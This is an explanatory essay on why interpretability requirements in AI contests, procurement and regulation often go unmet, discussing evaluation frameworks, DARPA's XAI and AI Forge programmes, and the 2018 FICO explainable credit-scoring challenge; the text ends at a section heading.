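# Why interpretability requirements in contests and procurement so often go unmet

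## What an interpretability requirement is, and what counts as failing it

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how an artificial intelligence (AI) model reaches its outputs. Many writers use "explainability" to mean the same thing. Governments, contest organisers, public buyers and regulators have asked for it in systems that score borrowers, support medical diagnosis or sort job applicants. An interpretability requirement is a request of this kind that is meant to be binding, such as a contest rule, a clause in a tender or contract, or an article of a statute.

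To decide whether a supplier has met the requirement, an evaluator needs an operational definition, which states what to observe or measure. Many engineering requirements are easy to define this way. For example, a buyer who needs a pump that moves 40 litres a minute can time it. For an interpretable model, the buyer must first decide who should be able to understand it and what would count as understanding.

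### Models that people can read and models that they cannot

A neural network multiplies its input numbers by other numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes them through more layers of the same kind until it produces an output. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights, often millions or billions of them, by adjusting them until the outputs fit the training data. Anyone who has the model can print out every weight, but a single weight seldom corresponds to anything a person would recognise as a reason, and each decision depends on very many weights acting together. An engineer who opens a bank's loan network, for example, will find tables of numbers but no written rule such as "refuse anyone with two missed payments".

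Such a model is usually called a black box. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues for readable models over explanations of unreadable ones. It uses "black box" both for functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and for functions that a company keeps secret. The difference matters when drafting a requirement, because a contract or a court can compel a company to disclose a secret formula, but disclosure doesn't make a complicated function simpler.

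An inherently interpretable model is simple or structured enough for people to read directly. A lender might use a scorecard that starts every applicant at 500 points, subtracts 40 for each missed payment and adds 60 for five years in one job, then approve anyone above 520. Rudin's example is a list of three if-then rules that uses a person's age, sex and number of earlier offences to predict whether they will be arrested within two years.

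A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training to a model that people cannot read directly. In Rudin's credit example, the method produces a general statement that the black box rates people who are behind on their current credit as more likely to default on a new loan. Feature attribution, a common type of post-hoc explanation, divides responsibility for an output among the inputs. For one refused loan, it might assign 60% of the refusal to missed payments, 30% to existing debt and 10% to a short job history. LIME and SHAP, two widely used software tools, produce feature attributions.

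Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. If a bank blames a refusal on low income when its network ignored income and responded to the postcode, the explanation is unfaithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they trust the model more when it is right and make better decisions. The highlighting is useful even though it has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer, so showing that an explanation helps users does not show that it is faithful.

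Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that when a model is called inherently interpretable, someone still has to verify the claim. They want researchers to grade faithfulness on a scale, because an explanation approximates the model and so loses information. Researchers have not settled how to do this. According to the 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, they still rely on indirect measures that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

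### From a wish to a test

A requirement such as "The system shall be explainable" is too vague to test, and formal definitions only partly solve this problem. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four definitions from software engineering. In one, information counts as an explanation if it makes any representative member of the target group understand the matter. In another, it need only contribute to that understanding. A system would fail the first definition if one typical customer remained confused, while almost any relevant message would pass the second. The paper adopts the second definition, adds a context and a goal, and proposes that an explanation should also have to be correct. An evaluator would still need a way to measure whether a system meets these conditions.

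Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed the first general scheme for measuring interpretability in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They begin with why people ask for interpretability. A machine that sorts letters by postal code needs no explanation, because its errors do little harm and the problem is well understood. But a lender who wants a "fair" model cannot list in advance every form that unfairness might take. People in that position ask for interpretability instead, hoping to inspect the model's reasoning for faults they could not specify. The requirement is then hard to check, because buyers who asked for interpretability because they lacked a complete list of criteria now need a criterion for interpretability itself.

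Doshi-Velez and Kim sort the possible tests into three kinds.

- **Application-grounded evaluation** puts real users on the real task, or on a part of it. Loan officers would work through actual applications with the explanations in front of them, and the evaluator would count how many of the model's mistakes they caught. The natural baseline is how well people do with explanations written by other people.
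- **Human-grounded evaluation** uses people on a simplified task, so that lay participants can replace scarce experts. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input (forward simulation), or say what would have to change for the output to change (counterfactual simulation).
- **Functionally-grounded evaluation** uses no people. A formula stands in for understanding, such as the number of rules in a list or the depth of a decision tree.

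Methods lower on this list cost less but give weaker evidence. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend formulas mainly for kinds of model already validated in experiments with people, and they leave open which formula suits which real task.

A complete criterion needs more than a choice among these tests. It has five parts, illustrated here by an invented requirement for a bank's loan model.

| Part of the criterion | Loan example |
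|---|---|
| Who is to understand | Applicants whom the bank has refused, with no training in statistics |
| What they are to understand | Why the model refused their own application |
| What they should then be able to do | Pick out a change that would have turned the refusal into an approval |
| How the evaluator measures it | 200 applicants, half of them with the explanation and half without, each choose one of four changes; the evaluator runs the changed application through the model |
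| The pass mark | At least 70% of those with the explanation choose correctly, and at least 30 percentage points more than those without it |

Changing the entry in the top row would change every row below it. A bank examiner wants to know how the model treats applicants in general, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call global interpretability. The applicant needs only the reasons for one decision, which is local interpretability. The examiner may also have days to study the question. The fourth row partly guards against explanations that are merely persuasive, because the model itself determines which answers are right.

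Requirements engineers have arrived at similar lists. In *From Quality Properties to Practice*, Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026) argue that an explainability requirement must state who needs the explanation, in which context, in what form, at what level of detail and with which acceptance criteria. In their study, eighteen software developers rated sample requirements. Among those drafted with the help of a language model, the one they found hardest to implement was for in-app explanations to make a mathematics app's interface easier to understand. It didn't specify which parts of the interface were hard to understand, when the explanations should appear or how to verify success.

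In *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) propose turning an ethical principle into a requirement for a public tender, then a contract clause, and finally an acceptance test, which a delivered system must pass before the buyer takes it. In their test, representative users would work through realistic scenarios. They warn that without such detail, explainability may remain a "best-effort feature". The proposal is conceptual, and they leave trials of it to later work.

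Interpretability research has the same gap. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that the field has enough methods but lacks criteria for judging them. Developers of ordinary machine-learning models must show gains on established benchmarks, but interpretability has no agreed equivalent. The research literature therefore has no ready-made pass mark for buyers to use.

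### Four ways of going unmet

An interpretability requirement can go unmet because the people responsible drop it, a proxy criterion replaces it, a supplier meets it formally without helping anyone understand the system, or nobody enforces it. These problems have different remedies, and one project can have several of them at once.

Teams rarely drop a requirement by formal decision. Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, watched eight practitioners at the lorry maker Daimler Truck draft explainability requirements for a driver-assistance feature. While brainstorming, the participants drifted towards performance and safety, which they knew how to measure, and gave explainability lower priority. Those who did write explainability requirements were unsure how to make them testable. When the group checked the finished document, it often discussed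 whether the wording was clear rather than whether the explanations would help a user. The exercise was small, its results are preliminary, and no real product lost a requirement in it, but it shows how a requirement could disappear without anyone opposing it.

A proxy criterion is a measurable stand-in for the quality that the buyer wants, such as user satisfaction in place of understanding. A system can do well on the proxy and still lack that quality. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which people saw photographs of meals, along with a simulated AI's explanations of its judgements about fat content. Some explanations showed similar meals, and others listed recognised ingredients. In the proxy task, 183 participants predicted what the AI would decide, and they trusted and preferred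 the explanations that showed similar meals. In the real task, participants judged the fat content themselves with the AI's help, and they trusted and preferred the ingredient lists. Yet they recognised the AI's errors better with the similar meals, so an evaluator who relied on their preferences would have picked the worse explanation for catching mistakes. The participants were online workers answering a low-stakes question, so the size of the effect may not carry over to doctors or loan officers, but the experiment does show that evaluators can't assume a proxy matches the goal.

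*Policy alone is probably not the solution* (Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that explanations can comply better with a written policy without becoming much easier for patients to follow. The researchers gave a policy on explanations to 194 graduate students, most of whom had work or internship experience in software or data science. The students then had to explain a model that screens eye images for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. For 70 of them, compliance with the policy counted towards their grade. Grading raised compliance on almost every item the researchers checked, but they judged that 85.7% of the graded explanations for patients still required expertise in machine learning, compared with 87.7% of the ungraded ones. No student's work complied fully with the policy. The researchers had interviewed clinicians and patients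 beforehand but did not test the explanations on patients.

The other 124 students received the policy as guidance, without enforcement, and assessed their own compliance. The text had six versions, which differed in detail and stated purpose, but these differences had almost no effect on what the students produced. They often reported complying when they plainly had not.

Public buyers rely on self-assessment too. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, asks AI vendors to fill in a fact sheet of 23 questions and mainly checks whether the answers are complete. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, scored 39 finished sheets. Twenty-two received the lowest mark on training data, including one where the vendor wrote only that the data were "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one reported no performance results. The sheets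 concern disclosure more than interpretability, but vendors would probably answer an interpretability clause the same way if nobody checked the substance of their answers.

### How often requirements fail

Some interpretability requirements were met in the sense that an organiser or buyer set a test, ran it, and received work that passed, though the test may not have measured understanding.

No count exists of how often such requirements fail. The nearest figures cover research papers, not suppliers under an obligation. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI and could identify only 128, or 0.7%, that tested explanations on people. That figure is probably too low, because their search of titles and abstracts did not include the common phrase "user study". An earlier survey they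 cite, of 300 papers from leading conferences, put the share at one in five.

On legal duties, *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of studies of the European Union's data-protection law, describes a test of seven companies that together hold at least 90% of the Swedish home-insurance market. Three of the seven provided nothing about the basic workings of the insurance when asked for meaningful information. In Australia, the ADM+S Centre's *AI Transparency in Practice* could find no AI transparency statement for 30 government bodies that might have been required to have one, though the responsible agency considers them exempt.

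The claim that interpretability requirements often go unmet therefore rests on individual cases. These cases are probably not typical, because large public programmes and open disputes leave records, while a clause that a small buyer forgot or a supplier met without dispute usually leaves none.

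## An explanation that helps the user: DARPA's Explainable AI programme

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds research for the US military. In August 2016 it invited proposals for a programme called Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI), which ran from May 2017 until 2021. Under the programme's criterion, a good explanation would help the person who relies on an AI system to understand that system and do their own work better.

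Older AI programs were easier to explain. They reasoned with rules and symbols that people could more or less read, so a program could print its chain of inference. But they were expensive to build and coped badly with real-world complexity. Machine learning gave better results, but people could not follow its models. DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), therefore describes the problem of explanation as partly a result of AI's success.

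### What DARPA asked for

DARPA wanted users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Trust is appropriate when people rely on a system where it performs well and overrule it where it doesn't. By that standard, an explanation that made users equally confident in right and wrong answers would fail, even if they liked it.

The target user was someone who depends on a system's decisions, recommendations or actions. DARPA chose two problem areas with such users in mind.

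In data analysis, the user was an intelligence analyst. Algorithms search large collections of video, images and records and recommend items to investigate. They often raise false alarms, and their accuracy can decline as the incoming data change. The analyst has to decide which recommendations to spend more time on and which to include in a report.

In autonomy, the user was a test operator deciding how and when to use a new autonomous system. Conditions in the field often differ from those the designers planned for, so the operator needs some idea of how the system will behave in untested situations. Teams would work in simulation. DARPA was most interested in the higher-level decisions that matter to a mission, and much less in low-level motor control.

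The call suggested three ways to produce explanations and left teams free to propose others. A team could alter a neural network so that it learned features people can recognise. It could start from an inherently interpretable model and try to raise its accuracy. Or it could treat any model as a black box, observe how the outputs change with the inputs, and infer a simpler model that behaves similarly. LIME, one of the two common feature-attribution tools, relies on this kind of probing. Each team also had to build an interface that let users question an explanation and ask for more detail.

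### The planned test

DARPA divided the four years into two phases. For the first 18 months, teams would demonstrate their technology on problems they had chosen themselves. For the next 30 months, a government evaluator would test every team on common problems, in seven steps:

1. The evaluator gives each team a problem domain, with training data or a simulator, and describes the tasks that users might face.
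2. The team trains an explainable model for those tasks.
3. The team connects the model to its explanation interface.
4. Users work on related tasks while the system delivers and explains its decisions.
5. The decisions and explanations help or hinder the users' work.
6. The evaluator measures the model's accuracy, and also how well the explanations help users understand and manage the system.
7. The evaluator runs existing machine-learning methods with a basic interface, to provide a baseline.

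Suppose analysts review 100 flagged videos, 80 of which are false alarms. They catch 70 of these with the new system and 55 with the baseline. The new system helped, but the improvement might come from a more accurate model or a clearer screen. To attribute the improvement to the explanations, the evaluator would also need a group of analysts who used the new model with its explanations switched off. The seven steps do not include that comparison.

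Trials with users are slow, so DARPA planned three levels of testing. Developers would run automated checks as often as they liked. Perhaps once a month they would show explanations to online workers, and once a year they would hold more intensive trials in which people carried out complex tasks. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a similar hierarchy of methods a year later.

DARPA had five kinds of measure for the explanations themselves. One concerned the user's mental model, which is a person's working idea of how a system behaves.

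| Measure | What the evaluator would look for |
|---|---|
| User satisfaction | Users rate the explanation as clear and useful |
| Mental model | Users understand individual decisions and the system's strengths and weaknesses, and can predict what it will do |
| Task performance | Users make better decisions with the explanation |
| Trust | Users rely on the system in the right circumstances |
| Correction | Users can find the system's mistakes and put them right |

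DARPA ranked these abilities roughly by difficulty. Explaining a single decision was the most basic, and explaining the whole model's strengths and weaknesses was more advanced. Letting users correct mistakes was the hardest, and DARPA thought it beyond most machine-learning techniques of the time.

User satisfaction is weak evidence that an explanation helps, as the food-photograph experiment by Buçinca and colleagues showed. An appealing but unhelpful explanation is less likely to pass a prediction test, because the user's prediction is checked against what the system does next. But none of the five measures directly tests whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

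The call supplied three of the five parts of a checkable criterion: the intended user, what that user should understand, and what they should then be able to do. DARPA called the measurement of explanations "a research challenge in its own right" and planned for the evaluator to settle the metrics with the developers during the first phase. Teams had to demonstrate the effectiveness of their systems in the later evaluations, but DARPA did not set a pass mark for how large an improvement would be enough.

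### How the evaluation changed

Eleven teams built explainable systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. The US Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator. The programme held three major evaluations, one in the first phase and two in the second, as DARPA had planned, but their content changed a good deal.

In the call, DARPA had asked for common test problems, general enough to avoid "a unique, tailored problem for each research project". Once the work was under way, the programme's managers dropped them because they thought they would learn more by trying many approaches in many domains. The teams' projects came to include indoor navigation by a robot, answering questions about videos, and an interactive debugger for poisoned training data.

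The programme's breadth made its methods hard to compare. If one team's explanations help people direct a robot and another's help people search video, nobody can say which method explains better, because the tasks, users and baselines all differ. A buyer choosing between the methods in 2021 would have had no common score to compare them by.

DARPA had also hoped to predict which explanations would work before testing them on people. It asked the psychology team to summarise existing theories of explanation, turn them into a computational model within two years, and check the model's predictions against the other teams' evaluation results. The team produced the summary, but the computational model proved "a bridge too far". Instead, the team produced descriptive models of the stages through which an explanation affects a user's understanding and performance. These models helped researchers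 decide what to measure in user studies but could not replace the studies, which the programme's managers still regarded as the gold standard when the programme ended.

For the programme's final year, a group led by Eric Vorm at the Naval Research Laboratory developed the Explanation Scoring System. Despite its name, it graded the design of user studies. Evaluators used it to assess the task and domain, the explanations and interface, the choice of users, the hypothesis, and how the researchers collected and analysed their data.

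A high score therefore meant that a team had run a sound study. Suppose one team states its hypothesis in advance, compares two large groups of trained operators and finds that its explanations make no difference. Another asks ten colleagues whether they like its heat maps, and all ten do. The first team should score higher on design, although only the second has a favourable result. This is a sensible way to grade research, but an evaluator who wanted to know whether an explanation worked would still have to read the findings and decide whether the effect was large enough.

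### What the user studies found

The teams' studies involved about 12,700 participants. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through an experiment, in person or by video call. The other 10,800, or 85%, worked through one on their own, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. A review board at the researchers' institution and then a military office examined each study's protocol.

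Those numbers made the programme an unusually large source of evidence in a field where Suh and colleagues found that few papers test explanations on people. But most participants worked without supervision, often on websites open to the general public, so their results are weaker evidence about an intelligence analyst who has hundreds of recommendations to review and will be held responsible for missing a threat.

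Across the studies, people preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that gave decisions without explanation, but explanations did not always improve people's performance. The task had to be hard enough for an explanation to help. A person who can already see that a photograph shows a lorry gains nothing from a map of the pixels that led the model to the same answer. Reading explanations also took mental effort, which could make performance worse. Explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, and especially in unusual cases. Their measured effect could change as people spent longer with a system.

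These findings make a simple pass mark hard to interpret. If the AI is right in 95 of 100 test cases, users spend effort on 100 explanations but have only five chances to catch an error. If the evaluator picks cases so that the AI is wrong in 40 of them, the same explanations may look far more valuable. An evaluator could move a product from fail to pass by changing the share of cases the AI gets wrong, so a requirement has to state that share and justify it by the conditions in which people will use the system.

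An experiment at Oregon State University also shows how much the choice of measure matters. In it, 124 people with no training in AI watched a program play a simple strategy game. One group received no explanations. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the scene that most influenced the program. A third saw bar charts that broke down the rewards the program expected from each possible move, and a fourth saw both.

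The researchers scored how well each participant understood the program. Only the group with both kinds of explanation did significantly better than the group with none. That group also reported a disproportionately heavy mental load, and in some situations its members predicted the program's next move worse than the other groups did. DARPA's list counted general understanding and prediction as parts of one measure, the user's mental model, but in this experiment the combined explanation improved understanding while sometimes making prediction worse.

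Another Oregon State project gave people a routine for using explanations, adapted from the US Army's after-action reviews. In these reviews, soldiers compare what they expected to happen in an exercise with what did happen, discuss why, and record what they learned. In the adapted routine, users assess an AI program that plays a strategy game. They state what the program should do, watch what it does, examine the explanation for the difference, and write down a conclusion before moving on.

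In a controlled experiment with people who knew that kind of game, those who followed the review found more of the program's faults than those who did not, and located them more precisely. On average, they were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault. This effect comes from the review procedure and the explanations together, so it does not show how much the explanations would help users who had them without the procedure. It suggests that a requirement could reasonably cover how users work with explanations as well as the software that produces them.

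A team at Rutgers University worked with medical experts, who are much closer than online workers to the kind of user DARPA had in mind. Its AI model examined chest X-rays for pneumothorax, a condition in which air outside the lung makes it collapse. The team explained each diagnosis with examples chosen by a method called Bayesian teaching, which starts from a mathematical model of how a learner changes their beliefs after seeing examples. In its basic form, the probability of choosing a set of examples *D* to convey a conclusion *c* is

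P(choose *D* | *c*) ∝ P(learner concludes *c* | *D*) × P(*D*)

Here *c* is the AI's own judgement, and P(*D*) is the probability that the method would pick that set before taking the learner into account. Suppose two sets have equal P(*D*). If the simulated learner would reach the AI's judgement with probability 0.8 after seeing the first set and 0.4 after seeing the second, the method chooses the first, more informative set twice as often as the second.

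The experts who saw these explanations could predict the AI's diagnoses. They were also more willing to certify correct diagnoses than wrong ones, which is close to what DARPA meant by appropriate trust. A hospital would need to know more before relying on this result, above all how often experts still approved a wrong diagnosis. Experts can be more willing, on average, to certify correct diagnoses and still miss a dangerous number of errors.

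Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found that users trusted a system more when it could take their advice than when it only gave them explanations. The programme's managers considered this promising, because people would probably prefer a system they could quickly correct. The result is weaker than the one at Rutgers, though, because it does not show that users trusted the system when they should have.

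In 2016 DARPA described an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability, with deep neural networks at the accurate end and decision trees at the explainable end. By 2021 the programme's managers had evidence that explainability could sometimes improve accuracy. Training a system to produce explanations as well as answers provides more information for correcting it, and the system may learn a better representation of its subject. The managers did not think this would always happen, and they wanted more research on when it does. A supplier who resists an interpretability requirement by arguing that it must reduce accuracy would need to show that it does so in that particular case.

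### Research without a pass mark

In the programme's defence, DARPA was paying for research, not buying a product. It could fund the teams through procurement contracts, but the call sought new science and excluded proposals that offered mainly small improvements on existing practice. A buyer can write an acceptance test only when a suitable measure exists. DARPA was trying to develop one, so learning that an explanation overloads its users was useful.

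It also made sense for developers to help define the metrics, because this was a research programme and their knowledge of what their systems could do was useful. The same arrangement would be a weakness in an acceptance test, where a supplier has a reason to favour measures on which its own product does well.

The programme did produce better methods. The Explanation Scoring System gave evaluators a structured way to tell a careful user study from a careless one. A public buyer could use similar criteria to assess the studies that suppliers offer as evidence. The programme's managers also learned that the most effective teams combined computer scientists with experimental psychologists or specialists in human-computer interaction. They collected the programme's code, papers and reports in a public toolkit.

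This defence is less convincing as a reason for dropping the common problems, because researchers need comparisons too. The managers concluded that no explanation suits every type of user, just as a doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a review board. But the programme could have run a small set of shared tasks alongside the varied projects. Without them, it could show that particular explanations helped particular people, but it could not rank the methods or establish how much help a buyer should expect.

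DARPA never set a level of explanation that the teams had to reach, so they cannot be said to have failed its requirement. The programme comes closest to a case of substituting a proxy. At the level of the whole programme, evaluators scored the quality of studies, not the effect of explanations on users. The substitution was only partial, because each team measured that effect in its own experiment. When the programme ended, its managers still wanted measures of explanation that were "well established, well understood, and easily implemented" by developers.

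### AI Forge and "operational interpretability"

DARPA returned to the subject in 2026 with AI Forge, a programme it developed with the US National Science Foundation, in collaboration with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that works with AI companies on testing. The 1 June announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), lists interpretability as one of three research areas. The stated objective is to move beyond "explanations in routine settings" towards "operational interpretability".

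DARPA's *AI Forge*, the report that accompanied the announcement, describes operational interpretability by what it should provide. Methods should work at scale, allow verification and suit particular user roles. They should cover both a model's internal mechanisms and the behaviour of systems that users can observe only from outside. Personnel should be able to use them to understand a model's reasoning and uncertainty, anticipate its failures and oversee it.

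The report turns this aim into five research challenges.

- **Causes inside the model.** Researchers are to identify which internal mechanisms cause a decision and how those mechanisms will behave under stress, so that operators can predict, explain and audit what the model does. DARPA considers many current methods inadequate because they show only that a feature was associated with an output.
- **Failures that develop slowly.** Researchers are to trace a failure to its origin after a long series of interactions, without access to the model's internals. A supply-planning system might misread one fuel figure on Monday and send a convoy out short of fuel on Friday, after hundreds of steps that each looked reasonable.
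- **Automatic explanation.** Software is to generate explanations for different users and for text, images, sound and other sensor data, while continuous checks test whether those explanations are true.
- **AI agents.** These are systems that set intermediate goals, make plans, use software tools and update a memory as they go. An operator should be able to find out why an agent took a whole sequence of actions.
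- **Scientific discovery.** Researchers are to find ways to evaluate scientific work by AI systems that know more than the human experts who check it.

The last of these is more about checking an AI system's results than explaining how it reached them. The other four stay close to interpretability, but their emphasis differs from that of the 2016 programme. DARPA then wanted to explain decisions to the people who depended on them, and it was prepared to count clear explanations and satisfied users as part of success. In 2026 it wants testable claims about what causes a system's behaviour and what the system will do next.

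Faithfulness has also become more important. One approach DARPA suggested in 2016 was to use reasoning and story generation to "rationalize" plausible accounts of a system's behaviour. In its 2026 report, DARPA warns that automated methods may produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" and lead people to trust a system too much. An explanation that users found convincing could have earned credit under the earlier programme's satisfaction measure but could be a hazard for the later programme.

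The systems have changed too. In a typical XAI study, the decision concerned an image, a robot's route or a move in a game, and a user could look at it alongside its explanation. An agent may take thousands of actions before anyone notices a problem, so explaining each one is nearly useless to a busy operator. The AI Forge challenges therefore include records of past behaviour, monitors that detect when an agent departs from the operator's intent, and methods that suggest where the departure began.

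DARPA wants "rigorous, mission-relevant benchmarks" for all this work, but its report names none for interpretability and sets no pass mark. An operator who must "accurately predict" a model's behaviour might have to be right 60% of the time or 99%, on familiar cases or deliberately difficult ones. Like the XAI call, the report describes what success would let people do and leaves researchers to work out how to measure it.

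DARPA planned to revise the challenges every six months, and a second version has already narrowed them. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, a page from the company that runs the programme's online platform, lists only two for interpretability, predicting emerging failure and establishing causal accountability. Checking AI-generated science has moved to a new research area called AI assurance. The central question for interpretability is now whether people can detect a failure early enough to act, find its cause and learn how to correct it. Correction was the most ambitious item on DARPA's list in 2016.

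The narrower wording should make tests easier to design, because an evaluator can count how many failures a method predicts, how early the warnings come and how many are false. But predicting failures would not by itself make a system interpretable. A statistical alarm might warn of most failures while the operator still has no idea why they occur, so the second challenge, on causes, has to meet most of the original demand for understanding. This challenge is also harder to score, because an evaluator needs to know the true cause before judging whether someone has found it.

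AI Forge projects are much shorter than those in the XAI programme. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, describes planned projects of up to a year, with budgets from $750,000 to $3 million or more. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* gives a limit of $1.5 million for the first round. University teams present their ideas to a Governing Council, which chooses the projects, and demonstrate their results to it after 12 months. The programme uses separate criteria to decide which proposals to fund, but a strong proposal is not evidence that the finished method helps an operator.

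The first round has closed to applicants, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*. The platform listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published outcomes.

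## An explanation that judges score: prize contests in credit and health care

In a prize contest, every entrant works on the same problem, so judges can make the direct comparisons that DARPA gave up when it dropped its common test problems. Two American contests offered prizes for explanations of AI predictions. The credit-scoring company FICO ran one in 2018, and the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older people, held the other from 2019 to 2021. FICO measured how well and how quickly people could use an explanation to predict a model's output, while the Medicare agency relied on the opinions of family doctors.

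### The FICO challenge

FICO, whose scores dominate consumer lending in the United States, announced the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge in December 2017, with Google and five universities as partners. According to Quartz's *FICO is running a competition with Google*, FICO released data from real, anonymised applications for home equity lines of credit, which let homeowners borrow against the part of their home's value that they own outright. The applicants had asked for between $5,000 and $150,000.

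The dataset has about 10,000 applications and 23 variables, such as the number of months since the last missed payment. Entrants had to build a model that predicted whether a borrower would default, defined as falling at least 90 days behind on payments at any time in the first two years. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) note in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* that about half the borrowers in this unusually risky group defaulted.

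FICO asked for explanations of the whole model and of individual predictions. It also wanted predicted risk to move in only one direction as certain variables increased. Without this constraint, a longer credit history might count against an applicant, which would be hard to justify to them and could break fair-lending rules.

The contest did not clearly require a model that people could read. Duke University's team, which described its entry in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), thought entrants could satisfy the guidelines by providing information about the model, such as which variables mattered most. The great majority of entrants built a black box and explained it afterwards.

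### What the score rewarded

To choose the winner, FICO gave the explanations to data scientists who knew the subject but hid the model's predictions from them. The data scientists then had to work out what the model would predict. According to *AI Explainability 360* (2021), an account of IBM's explanation software, their accuracy counted for 70% of an entry's score and the time they took for 30%:

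score = 0.7 × accuracy of the data scientists' predictions + 0.3 × speed

Suppose FICO measured speed on a scale from 0 to 1. With one entry, the data scientists predict 95% of the model's outputs and earn 0.9 for speed, so the entry scores 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.935. With a second entry, which has a longer explanation, they predict 90% of the outputs and earn 0.4 for speed, so it scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75.

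Doshi-Velez and Kim call this test forward simulation. Including time in the score makes sense, since a loan officer with fifty files to review cannot spend an hour on each.

But the formula doesn't measure whether the model's predictions about borrowers are correct. A model that approves everyone, for example, can be explained in one sentence, and a data scientist who reads that sentence will predict every output correctly within seconds. FICO also wanted accurate models and would presumably have rejected such an entry, but a team with a serious entry could still gain more by simplifying its model than by improving its predictions.

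### Six conditions against ten scorecards

IBM Research won first prize with a model that consisted of two rules, each with three conditions. *TED* (2018), a paper on training AI systems to give explanations, reproduces one of them. It predicts that applicants will repay if they meet all of these conditions:

- They have at least 23 credit accounts with a satisfactory record.
- Their "external risk estimate", on which higher numbers are better, is at least 70.
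- They are using no more than 63% of the limit on their credit cards and similar accounts.

A person can apply this rule in a few seconds. *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (Dash, Günlük and Wei, 2018) describes IBM's method for finding such rules, which searches for those that make the fewest errors within a fixed limit on complexity. Each rule adds one point of complexity plus one for each condition, so IBM's winning entry would have a complexity of 2 × (1 + 3) = 8. The method suited FICO's score because both favoured short rules.

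Duke's model is closer to the scorecards that banks have long used. It sorts the 23 variables into ten groups, such as missed payments and the length of the credit history. Within each group, an applicant collects points according to the range in which each variable falls. An external risk estimate below 64, for example, adds 1.799 points. The model converts the points in each group into a risk and then combines the ten risks:

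risk for group *k*: r*ₖ* = σ(b*ₖ* + points in group *k*)

overall risk: r = σ(b + α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + … + α₁₀r₁₀)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training sets the points, the constants b and b*ₖ*, and the weights α, which determine how much each group counts. Anyone can follow the whole calculation, but few people could do it in their heads.

Rudin, a member of the Duke team, compared the two entries with the best black boxes the team had trained on the same data.

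| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's two rules | 71.8% | 0.62 |
| Duke's ten scorecards | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Best black boxes | 73% | 0.80 |

The black-box accuracy comes from a collection of decision trees, and the black-box AUC from a small neural network. Out of 10,000 applications, Duke's model would correctly classify about 200 more than IBM's and about 80 more than the best black box. The difference of 80 is too small to matter much, because accuracy in the team's tests typically varied by about two percentage points from one part of the data to another.

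AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a model ranks people by risk. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who didn't, with a tie counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Duke's model therefore ranks about four in five of these pairs correctly.

IBM's rules are at a disadvantage here because they give only a yes or a no, which produces many ties. Suppose a rule flags 72% of defaulters and clears 70% of everyone else. Given a random defaulter and a random non-defaulter, it orders them correctly with probability 0.72 × 0.70 = 0.504 and ties them with probability 0.72 × 0.30 + 0.28 × 0.70 = 0.412. AUC counts a tie as half, so the rule's AUC is 0.504 + 0.206 = 0.71.

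That is also the average of 72% and 70%, and it equals the rule's accuracy when half the borrowers default. An AUC of 0.62 is therefore hard to reconcile with an accuracy of almost 72%. The Duke team may have calculated it from something other than the rules' yes-or-no answers. A corrected figure of about 0.72 would make IBM's model look better, but still well below the others. That gap would matter to a bank that wanted to lend only to the safest fifth of its applicants, because two rules cannot identify that fifth.

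Chen and colleagues also objected that IBM's rules do not directly use missed payments or how long accounts have been open, two of the several parts of a credit history that lenders normally consider. An applicant might reasonably complain that the bank had ignored most of their record.

Duke's results are better evidence that this problem didn't need a black box than that Duke's model was the best. The team tested many kinds of model and found that most performed about equally well once it had divided the variables into ranges. This step makes a model easier to read, and it also improved the black boxes, raising the accuracy of one small neural network from 68.4% to 73.1%. But all 23 variables already meant something to a lender, so the same result may not hold for photographs or text, where a model has to find useful features in the pixels or words.

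### Two prizes and several accounts of the result

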